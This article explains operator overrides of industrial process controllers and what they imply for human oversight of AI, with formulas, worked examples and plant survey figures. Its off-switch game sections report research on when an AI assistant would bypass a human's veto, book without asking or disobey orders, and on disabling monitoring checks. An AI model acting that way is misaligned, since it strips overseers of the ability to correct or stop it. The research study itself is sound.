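# Operator override of automated controllers and what it implies for human oversight of AI

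## What it means to override an automated controller

An automated controller is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it without waiting for a person. Thermostats and autopilots are examples, and a refinery has hundreds of controllers. Most controllers have an operator, a person who runs or supervises the process and can take over from the controller. An override is a human action that replaces, reverses or blocks the controller's decision. Engineers in industrial plants mostly worry about overrides because they cost money, while people who write rules for artificial intelligence want overrides to be possible because they may prevent harm.

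Operators at a petrochemical refinery overrode the automatic temperature control on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The control gave them so much trouble that they ran the column by hand, and they usually sent the temperature above its target and then below it. Michael Brown, a consultant who repairs such controls, describes the case in instrumentation.co.za's *Control loop* (2018). He found a valve that was three or four times too large for its job and sometimes didn't move for 11 seconds after a command. He could not replace it on the spot, so he changed the controller's settings to compensate. The control then responded about 12 times faster than before and kept the temperature within 0.15°C.

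While the operators ran the column by hand, the refinery got no benefit from the automatic control it had paid for. The general claim is that automation is useful only when people let it act, and only for the decisions they leave to it. Brown's case fits that claim, but the operators had switched the control off because it worked badly, and somebody had to fix it before it was worth leaving on.

### Loops, setpoints and modes

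A control loop, or feedback loop, consists of a sensor, a controller and something the controller can move, usually a valve. In a loop that controls temperature, the operator enters a target temperature, called the setpoint. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint and uses the difference, called the error, to calculate how far to open the valve. Moving the valve changes the flow of heat, which changes the temperature. The sensor then measures the temperature again, and the cycle repeats.

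The controller moves the valve in automatic mode, but in manual mode the operator sets the valve opening and the controller's calculation has no effect on the process. Designers make the switch easy. On the controller in ManualsLib's *Section 8 Operation Examples*, the operator presses one button and the manual output starts at the last automatic output, so the switch doesn't jolt the process. In manual mode, which Brown calls the "infinitely slow tune", the valve then stays where it is until somebody moves it, even if the temperature changes.

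The usual controller for a single loop is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives an estimate of 5 billion such loops worldwide. A PID controller computes its output $u$ from the error $e$:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term reacts to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so even a small error will move the valve if it lasts long enough. The third reacts to how fast the error is changing. Tuning a controller means choosing the three constants. At the refinery, Brown raised the proportional setting from 0.75 to 6, which made the controller react eight times as strongly to the same error. He also made the integral action somewhat faster and left out the derivative term.

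His column had two loops, one inside the other. The temperature controller's output served as the setpoint for a second controller, which measured the flow and moved the valve. Engineers call this cascade control, and it gives an operator two places to take over. If the operator puts the flow controller in manual, the temperature controller can no longer affect the valve.

A PID loop controls one measurement, and in a distillation column the loops interfere with each other. More heat at the bottom drives light components upwards but carries some heavier ones along. Sending more condensed liquid back down from the top washes those out but spoils the product at the bottom. The trade magazine Control describes this as a tug-of-war. Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates many loops at once, using a mathematical model of how each valve or setpoint affects each measurement. At every step the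 program predicts where the process is heading and searches for the moves with the best predicted result that crosses no limit. It carries out the first of those moves, then measures again and repeats the calculation. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) points out that the result can only be as good as the model.

The gain from MPC comes largely from running close to limits. A plant often earns most when some temperature, pressure or flow is at its permitted maximum, but a process that fluctuates has to run well below the maximum to avoid crossing it. Boder explains in *Switching off*, an article for chemical engineers, that MPC first reduces the fluctuations and then moves the average closer to the limit. He compares it to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway, with the driver taking over in a traffic jam. Hebert (2012) warns in *Under the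 Hood with MPC* that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, so operators still have to know the process.

Model predictive control (MPC) usually sits above the PID loops and sends them their setpoints. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides on how engineers layer plant control, puts the operator on the same level as MPC. Either can choose the setpoints, and manual control is still common, according to the slides.

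### Ways of overriding

The mildest intervention is to change a setpoint. On a single PID loop, operators do this routinely and it overrides nothing. It becomes an override when the operator replaces a setpoint chosen by a higher-level program. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) describes how an optimiser can handle this by holding the operator's value fixed and recalculating the remaining setpoints around it.

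Taking manual control goes further, because the operator moves the valve directly. In the refrigerator design, the affected part of the controller can no longer use that valve, and the rest of the system has to treat the operator as one more subsystem acting on the process. Manual control can cover a single valve or a whole unit. Boder observes that when a large MPC application has a problem, operators tend to switch off the whole application and do not always isolate the faulty part. Operators who distrust an MPC program with an outdated model may also go only partway to manual control, turning off the program but leaving the PID loops below it in automatic. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* (2014) calls this "stepping down".

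Clamping means leaving a controller switched on but setting its limits so tight that it can hardly act. Boder was once called to a refinery's catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Several controllers there ran under one overall optimiser, which somebody had turned off and left off for quite a while. Boder found that the operators had gradually narrowed the high and low limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures. Nearly every controller was up against a limit, and the optimiser had no freedom left. He says this is the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

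Some systems only give advice, and the operator overrides them by rejecting a recommendation. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for plants that separate air into its component gases. When the operator asks for help, the system's advisor displays recommended values for the next step. The operator still makes every move by hand and can ignore the advice. The system also includes a "safety supervisor", a program that takes control when the operator hands it over and returns it once the process has settled.

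Disabling an automated system or safeguard means switching it off, so that it makes no decisions. The effects of disabling a safeguard can stay hidden for a long time, because a safeguard does nothing until the process leaves its safe range. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Controlling the running of a column* explains that when a fault occurs on a distillation column, alarms go off first, and if the fault persists, automatic safety devices change certain setpoints or shut the plant down. An operator who disables one of these devices will notice no difference until there is a fault.

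Plants like to sum all this up in one number, the time in automatic, which is the share of running time that a controller spends in its intended automatic mode. Industry also calls it uptime or service factor. The log behind the number often records only whether the controller was on, and such a log misses a good deal:

| What the operator does | What a log of "controller on" shows |
|---|---|
| Changes a setpoint that a program chose | On |
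| Takes manual control of the whole controller | Off, so the override is visible |
| Takes manual control of one valve under MPC | On, if the rest of the program keeps running |
| Steps down from MPC to PID loops | Off for the MPC program, but automatic for each loop |
| Clamps the limits | On |
| Rejects a recommendation | On |
| Disables a safeguard | On, because the safeguard is a separate system |

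Allan Kern, a control consultant, makes the same complaint in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*. He writes that advanced controllers commonly stay on while performing very badly, so a high service factor does not mean that a controller is working well. He would also count the changes operators make to setpoints, outputs and modes, and track how much the controller moves the variables it is supposed to move. The second measure should expose clamping, since a clamped controller hardly moves anything, but neither measure would reveal a disabled safeguard.

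### Use, misuse and disuse

Whether an override is a mistake depends on what the automation would have done otherwise. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms that most later writers have adopted. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off, so turning a controller off counts as use. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation or relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result, and it can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

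*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each error. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See also caution that reliance is often a matter of degree, although the two terms suggest a choice between on and off. For example, an operator who clamps a controller still relies on it a little.

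A record of overrides is not enough to distinguish justified manual control from disuse, as the refinery column illustrates. Running the column by hand was defensible before Brown retuned the controller and would have been disuse afterwards, but the log would have shown "manual" in both periods.

### The same vocabulary for AI

The phrase "human in the loop" came to AI from control engineering. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace it to military research of the 1940s and 1950s, where the loop was a control loop and the human was one of its components. Engineers wanted that component to behave as simply as possible, ideally like an amplifier. The phrase's meaning has since shifted, and Anderson and Fort list ten senses of it. One comes from a European Commission expert group, which in 2019 defined it as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, a looser standard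 than a duty to approve each decision.

In the stricter sense, a human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, because inaction blocks the decision if the person is in the loop but lets it stand if they are on the loop. The air-plant operator reading recommendations is in the loop, while an operator watching MPC move the valves is on the loop.

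Researchers disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. The seminar report includes it among the forms of human involvement that serve oversight's aims. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows a stricter account by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, in which oversight proper happens on the loop. Under this account, a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, and someone who approves as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux also distinguish oversight by its timing. A person can watch in real time, review logs afterwards, or decide in advance what the system may do. In a plant, setting an MPC program's limits is a way of deciding in advance. Clamping corresponds to leaving an AI agent running but giving it so few permissions that it can do almost nothing.

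Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation, for example by stopping it or overriding its output. Intervening in this way is different from disabling the check on an AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two. It separates a task layer, where the AI and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, which monitors that work and can step in. In the paper's radiology example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the results with software that flags possible misdiagnoses.

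A radiologist who looks at a marked scan and decides there is no bleeding has overridden the AI, replacing its output with human judgement for one patient. A manager who turns off the flagging software has disabled a check on the AI, which makes its errors more likely to go unnoticed for every patient from then on. A tally of "human interventions" could count these two decisions equally.

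## How overriding cancels the gain from automation

A controller's advantage over the operator changes from hour to hour. It may be large while a refinery unit runs steadily near its limits, and negative during an upset that the controller's model does not cover. Let $g$ be the average advantage over all running time if nobody ever took over. Let $o$ be the share of time that operators override the controller, and $d$ its average advantage in those periods alone. During an override the plant does as well or as badly as it would by hand, so it gives up $d$ for a share $o$ of the time:

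$$\text{realised gain} = g - o\,d$$

Suppose the controller would raise profit by 5% and operators override it 30% of the time. If they override it at random times, $d$ equals $g$ and the realised gain is 5% − 0.3 × 5% = 3.5%. For the whole gain to disappear, $d$ would have to be 5% ÷ 0.3, or about 17%. The controller would then have added more than three times its average gain during the periods when it was off, and on average nothing in the other 70% of the time.

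A high share of manual operation is therefore a poor explanation, by itself, for a project that earned nothing. Either the overrides fell where the controller helps most, or they damaged its work elsewhere. (It is also possible that the controller was never worth 5%.)

### Where the overrides fall

There is some reason to expect a high $d$ in plants, because operators may be least comfortable at the limits where MPC is most profitable. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes against limits they don't understand. If those limits are the profitable ones, the plant loses the use of the controller when it would add the most profit.

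McBul, an engineer at the automation vendor Rockwell, describes a contrasting case. In some processes, the same valve movement has a large effect at one operating point and a small one at another. MPC has limited success there, and dissatisfied operators switch it off. They lose little by doing so, because $d$ is small or even negative in those periods. Both accounts are practitioners' observations, without a measured $d$.

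When $d$ is negative, overriding adds value, as when Boder's driver turns off cruise control in a traffic jam. Boder says the same of operators who take over during a major disturbance. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, when the controller would do 20% worse than they do. The realised gain is then 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 6%, more than the 5% the controller would achieve alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found something similar among child welfare call workers, who were more likely to override a risk score when the computer had badly miscalculated it.

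### Damage to the other loops

The formula assumes that an override affects only the period or loop that the operator takes over. That is a fair assumption for a single temperature loop but not for MPC, which moves many valves together. Oil & Gas Journal explains that a valve or setpoint stuck at its limit effectively drops out of the program's calculation. The program must then control the process with what remains, and it can react too strongly or too weakly, especially if the valves that dropped out had the most effect.

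Let $o$ now be the share of loops that operators override, and let $k$ be the average loss this causes in each of the others:

$$\text{realised gain} = g - o\,d - (1-o)\,k$$

If automation again gains 5% and operators override 30% of the loops at random, the remaining gain is 3.5%. If each remaining loop also loses 2%, the gain falls to 2.1%, and if each loses 5%, the gain disappears. Boder's catalytic cracker, with most of its limits clamped, was near that extreme.

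Ordinary downtime probably can't account for the losses that practitioners describe. Oil & Gas Journal cites an average controller uptime of 77% in ethylene plants, and says that MPC and optimisation programs commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. A controller switched off at random 23% of the time would lose 23% of its value. For downtime to remove half the value, $d$ would have to be about 2.2 times $g$. The two figures come from different plants, so the comparison is rough. The magazine's other explanations include models that no longer match the plant, which lower $g$ itself, and clamping, which doesn't show up in uptime figures.

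Economists divide the result in nearly the same way for algorithms that only give advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, separate the effect of implementing every recommendation directly from a "response effect" due to the people who receive the recommendations. Where people simply ignore some recommendations, the response effect is $-o\,d$. The response effect also includes any change the algorithm causes in how people decide cases where it recommends nothing.

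### One override rate, three results

Many automated decisions are simply right or wrong: a transaction is fraudulent or it isn't. If there are only two options, overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one spoils it, so

$$\text{errors} = \text{system errors} - \text{errors caught} + \text{false overrides}$$

Take a system that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. Its overseers override 50 decisions. The outcome depends on which 50:

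| Overrides that were right | Errors left | Accuracy | Share of system errors caught | Share of right decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 50 − 40 + 10 = 20 | 98% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 25 of 50 | 50 − 25 + 25 = 50 | 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 2.5 of 50 (random choice, on average) | 50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95 | 90.5% | 5% | 5% |

The override rate $r$ is 5% in every row. Override precision $q$ is the share of overrides that improved on the system's decision. Overriding changes accuracy by $r(2q-1)$, so it helps when more than half the overrides are right, and the override rate affects only the size of the change.

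Questions with more than two possible answers need a small correction, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, therefore multiply the override rate by the difference between the share of overrides that fix an error and the share that introduce one. They had AI models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each and took the most frequent answer, which a second method could then override. In one version, the model wrote eight programs to solve the problem, and the override went through if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. Per 100 cases, this corrected 2.81 errors and introduced 0.67. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.59 errors and introduced none, so the gain was slightly larger with fewer overrides. No people took part, but the same calculation applies when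 people do the overriding.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loss people incur by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss they incur by following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, it compares people's actual score with the best score anyone could reach while accepting the AI's advice equally often. In one of the experiments it reanalyses, people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. They lost much more by accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so persuading them to override more often would hardly have helped unless they also got better at choosing when to override.

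### When one error costs more than the other

The 50% mark holds only if both kinds of error cost the same. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action and a person can block it. Blocking a harmless action costs $B$, perhaps some wasted time. Letting a harmful one through costs $L$. An override that is right with probability $q$ saves $L$ with that probability and wastes $B$ otherwise, so on average it pays when $qL > (1-q)B$. The break-even precision is

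$$q^* = \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If a harmful action does 99 times as much harm as a needless block, the break-even precision is 1%, so an overseer who is wrong in 98 of every 100 overrides is still worth having. If instead a needless shutdown does nine times as much harm as the fault it might have prevented, 90% of shutdowns must be justified to break even. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same ratio in a hiring example, where an employer should hire an applicant only if the chance that the applicant is good exceeds the cost of a bad hire divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of rejecting a good applicant.

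A set of overrides can be worth making overall even if many of them are not. Suppose an overseer makes 50 overrides. Ten rest on solid evidence and are all correct, while the other 40 are whims and are all wrong. Precision is 20%, so if the break-even point is 10%, the 50 overrides together are worth making, but the overseer would do better without the 40 whims.

How much evidence should an overseer want before stepping in? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) takes the answer from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how people and sensors tell a signal from noise. The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and on the costs of the two errors, as well as on how well the observer can tell danger from safety. If a share $p$ of the actions are dangerous, the break-even rule becomes a condition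 on the evidence. The overseer should override when the evidence is at least

$$\frac{B}{L}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a safe one. With costs of 1 to 99 and one dangerous action in 1,000, the ratio is about 10. If one action in 20 is dangerous, it drops to about 0.2, and the overseer should block everything that doesn't look clearly safe.

### Why the rate says little about rare dangers

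The override rate mixes two kinds of override. Let $s$ be the catch rate, the share of dangerous decisions that people stop, and $f$ the false override rate, here the share of safe decisions that they stop. Then

$$r = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

When $p$ is small, nearly all of $r$ comes from $f$. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and its overseer blocks 2% of the safe ones. She makes about 200 overrides if she catches none of the dangerous actions and about 210 if she catches all ten. Chance alone would move a count of that size by about 14 in either direction, so nobody could use the logged count to tell the two cases apart. An overseer who blocks 2.1% of the safe actions and catches nothing dangerous would also make about 210 overrides.

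Precision isn't a good substitute for the catch rate either. The overseer who catches all ten dangerous actions has a precision of only about 5%. That is low, but it is far above the 1% needed to break even if a harmful action is 99 times as bad as a needless block.

A very low override rate can show that people are missing dangerous actions. The catch rate cannot exceed $r/p$, where $r$ is the override rate and $p$ is the fraction of actions that are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and people override one in 2,000, they miss at least half of the dangerous ones. But this calculation requires knowing $p$, and in practice people often don't.

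The overseer's sensitivity and criterion, two terms from signal detection theory, determine $s$ and $f$. Sensitivity is how well she can tell dangerous decisions from safe ones, and the criterion is how much evidence she requires before she steps in. If she starts to require less evidence but her sensitivity stays the same, she will catch more dangers and also block more harmless actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, points out that a change in accuracy can come from either source and that the remedies differ. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about people, that measures of accuracy and of agreement with an AI don't show whether the AI's design has changed how much evidence its users require.

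### A fixed habit and a better system

The loss from overriding is $o\,d$, so operators who keep overriding at the same rate lose more as the controller improves. If $g$ rises from 5% to 10% and operators still override a random 30% of the time, the loss rises from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The plant's net gain still rises from 3.5% to 7%, but this is only 3.5 points of the controller's 5-point improvement.

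With right-or-wrong decisions the habit can do more harm than good. The overseers in the first row of the table above catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 1.1% of right decisions. They are good at their job. If they keep exactly those rates while the system gets better, the result per 1,000 decisions is as follows:

| System errors | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
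| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10.5 | 10.7 |

Once the system makes fewer than about 13 errors per 1,000 decisions, the overseers add more errors than they remove. The break-even error rate is $f/(s+f)$. Because of false overrides, the total never falls below about 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, however good the system becomes.

If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false override, the same overseers remain worthwhile until the system errs in only about one decision in 7,500. An engineer who counts errors and a regulator who fears one rare disaster could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to keep them.

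Ma and Zhang's results suggest a similar effect when one AI model overrides another. Their weakest model lowered the observed accuracy of both stronger ones when it needed only five or six of its eight answers to agree before overriding them. But across all pairings in which a weaker model overrode a stronger one, the change was small enough to be due to chance. When a stronger model overrode the weakest one, accuracy rose at some agreement thresholds but never reached the stronger model's accuracy on its own.

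People may change their habits. McLaughlin and Spiess stress that how people respond to a recommendation depends on the whole system that produces it, including how it is explained and their experience with it. As a system improves, people could override less and avoid the growing loss. They could also stop paying attention, in which case the catch rate would fall too.

### The off-switch game

These calculations assume that an override works. A thermostat cannot resist one, but a more capable machine might if being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when such a machine would better serve its own objective by letting a person overrule it.

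The model has one human and one robot. The robot can take an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative. Its objective is to maximise the human's benefit, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

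A perfectly rational human who knows $U$ allows the action when it is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U,0)$. Without waiting, the robot can get at most the larger of the average $U$ and 0. The difference is its incentive to leave the switch alone:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) \;\ge\; 0$$

It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

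Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The formula for realised gain gives the same result with a negative $d$. Alice overrules Rob 40% of the time, in cases where the booking would have been worth −20 on average, so asking is worth 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18.

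If Rob is more confident, with values between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

### When the human makes mistakes

That narrow margin is what Neth attacks. Suppose that with probability $\epsilon$ Alice's answer is misleading, so that she refuses a hotel she would like or accepts one she wouldn't. Asking is then worth

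$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\,\epsilon$$

which falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Beyond that point Rob does better to book without asking. The less certain Rob of the first example could tolerate far more. The same calculation gives 18 − 26$\epsilon$ against 10, so asking remains better until Alice misleads Rob about 31% of the time. An assistant that is confident about what people want has little to gain from their corrections, and it takes few mistakes on their part to use that up.

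Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen this problem themselves. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They model a human who errs more often when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

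$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human reverses the robot's own best guess. The derivative $\pi'$ measures how closely the human's choice follows the action's real value. The term with $|\mu|$ is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning. A robot that is uncertain and faces a sensible human should wait, but one that is sure of itself and faces an erratic human should not.

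A designer could try to make the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Neth argues that misleading signals undermine the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, because the machine would defer anyway. Once people can mislead the machine, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, which may be just as hard to get right. He also objects that deferring is different from learning. Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself, but if misleading answers were common enough, he would book the hotel even after she refused. Neth grants for the sake of argument that AI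 systems choose by maximising expected benefit, though he notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorem describes an idealised agent and is not evidence of how any existing system behaves.

Some disobedience might be desirable. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot that always follows orders can do no better than the person who gives them. A robot that works out what the person wants from a series of imperfect orders can do better, and in the long run its advantage grows with the number of mistakes the person makes. But this requires a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should. The paper concludes that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

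Even perfect rationality in the human isn't enough for good oversight if the machine has information that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. The human knows which system she has but not which one the code is for, and the assistant has only the second piece of information. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

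If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, even though the assistant bypasses the human's veto half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that the obvious remedy, giving the human more information, can make the assistant defer less.

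Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, turn the single decision into a repeated one. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, if the AI gains by acting more independently, the human is no worse off. In one simulation, the AI had to cross a grid with patches of lava. The simulated human did not know the AI's destination and, when called on, picked a random move that avoided the lava. Both learned by trial and error, and the AI came to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. It reached its goal without any safety violations. The human would have been bad at steering the AI for the whole journey, but overrode it only where its own choice was dangerous, so $d$ was negative. In this model, however, the human can override the AI only when the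 AI asks.

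## Plant surveys of controllers run in manual or switched off

According to Nash's *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (2020), manufacturers relied for nearly 30 years on one man's estimate of how often plants run controllers in manual. In 1993 David Ender, president of the firm Techmation, wrote that a typical plant ran more than 30% of its PID controllers in manual, and that 65% of controllers were either badly tuned or detuned to hide some other fault. Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but Nash calls the findings anecdotal because plants at the time lacked the databases and software to analyse large numbers of loops. Some of Ender's evidence was also very thin, such as the 35.5% figure for valves with too much friction, which came from 11 of 31 valves on a single system.

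Chemical Processing's *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* still calls the 30% figure typical, and *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) also gives it, citing a 2015 source by Starr. It is unclear whether either figure comes from a new count.

In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller sorted 26,000 PID controllers by performance, using data that Honeywell, which makes control systems, had collected over two years around 2000. They classed 36% as "open loop", which meant that the controller was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the sample. A controller could therefore work normally in automatic for two-thirds of the time and still fall into this class. Some of the 36% were appropriately in open loop, such as a controller for a bypass flow that the plant uses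 only during startup. Many of those in manual were obsolete or couldn't run in automatic because of an operating problem. Elsewhere in the paper, Desborough and Miller put the share that operators had taken out of automatic at almost 30%, without explaining the difference.

The most recent count across many plants appears to be Nash's own. He is president of Control Station, which sells software for monitoring control loops, and in 2020 the company pooled anonymised data from 116 plants that use the software. It found that 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5% did so occasionally. A controller's normal mode is the one the plant intends for its loop, so a startup controller meant to be in manual isn't counted as outside its normal mode when it is in manual. Only 20% of controllers needed retuning, and 5% of loops had a badly sticking valve.

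Nash sees the fall from 30% to 14% as progress and credits much of it to better equipment. He may be right, but the two samples would probably differ even if the average plant had not changed. Ender saw plants that had hired his firm, and the 116 plants had all bought a product that identifies loops left in manual. The definitions also differ.

Realised gain depends more on $o$, the share of running time spent outside normal mode, than on the share of controllers involved. If 14% of controllers spend between half and all of their time outside normal mode, they contribute between 7 and 14 percentage points to $o$. The 5% that are occasionally outside it add at most another 2.5. On Control Station's data, $o$ is therefore between 7% and 16.5%, assuming the other loops stay in normal mode. At that rate, random overriding would reduce the potential gain from a plant's controllers by at most about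 a sixth.

### How advanced control fades

The figures for MPC and other advanced control are worse and harder to trace. Desborough and Miller write that as many as 30% of MPC controllers were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number so tightly that they might as well have been off, but they don't say how the controllers were counted.

Oil & Gas Journal cites a survey, mentioned by Shell, in which advanced control had an average uptime of 86%, alongside the 77% for ethylene plants. It took both numbers from a 2002 article in another trade journal. Because a clamped controller counts as on, these numbers are compatible with Desborough and Miller's, which look much worse. If controllers were on for 86% of the time and clamped for 30% of the time, they would be doing useful work for only 56%.

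The claim that advanced control often keeps only half its value after three years comes from a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling. One magazine adds that plants often start a new project much like the original within five years. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) reports a survey of users in which benefits fell by 30–50% on average within three years and could disappear within seven. The same page advertises a paper on how to keep more than $600,000 of benefits that a single application would otherwise lose.

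David Shook, who wrote the Oil & Gas Journal article, also describes what becomes of MPC applications over time:

| Share of applications | Support and monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months |
| 40% | Inadequate support, no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good support, no monitoring | Keep working, with reduced benefits |
| 10% | Adequate support and online monitoring | Benefits increase |

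Shook was chief technical officer of Matrikon, an automation vendor, and the second part of his article presents a software product for maintaining MPC. He cites no study for the four percentages. Neglected controllers plausibly do fail, and nearly everyone who works with them says so, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The lowest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* (2020) reports that in some cases fewer than 10% of installed advanced controls are "activated or optimized". These are presumably the worst cases its consultants saw, and the rest may include controllers that are on but badly adjusted.

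The decline in a controller's benefit is also a poor measure of operator overrides. An outdated model both reduces the benefit of running the controller and gives operators a reason to switch it off, and surveys that record only the remaining benefit cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

### What the losses add up to

The usual estimate of losses from bad control comes from "Invest in Control – Payback in Profit" (2001), a report by a UK government programme on energy efficiency. According to Nash, the report put these losses at 2–5% of throughput, 5–10% of yield and 5–15% of energy, and found that loops in manual were a primary source of them.

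The ranges are very rough, with the upper figure for energy three times the lower one, and Nash complains that the report did not break the losses down by industry. He gives the yield figure as 5–10% in his text and 5–15% in a caption. Official guidance has since repeated similar numbers with less and less detail. *Process control systems for energy efficiency*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives figures of up to 5% more throughput and up to 15% less energy. ASEAN LCEP's *Energy efficiency guidance for the food & beverage sector* also gives 5–15% for energy, with the caveat that the saving depends on the process and on how good the existing controls are.

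If operators run 30% of loops by hand and this alone wastes 5–15% of the plant's energy, then the formula $o\,d$ requires $d$, the saving from automatic control in those loops, to be between 17% and 50%, which is a lot. Process Engineering's *Are you in control?* (2002), which describes the work of the same UK programme, reports that BP cut its energy cost per tonne by 5–6% with better control of every kind. Either operators happened to choose the loops that matter most, or their manual loops upset the others, or most of the waste had some other cause.

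BP's savings also required more than leaving controllers on. Over five years, the company went from three to twelve engineers responsible for looking after control and finding profit opportunities. The chemical company Huntsman went from three to ten on Teesside and saved 2–6% on materials and energy. Its engineers retuned ordinary controllers and installed advanced ones where they thought it worthwhile. A plant that only banned manual mode would get few of these benefits.

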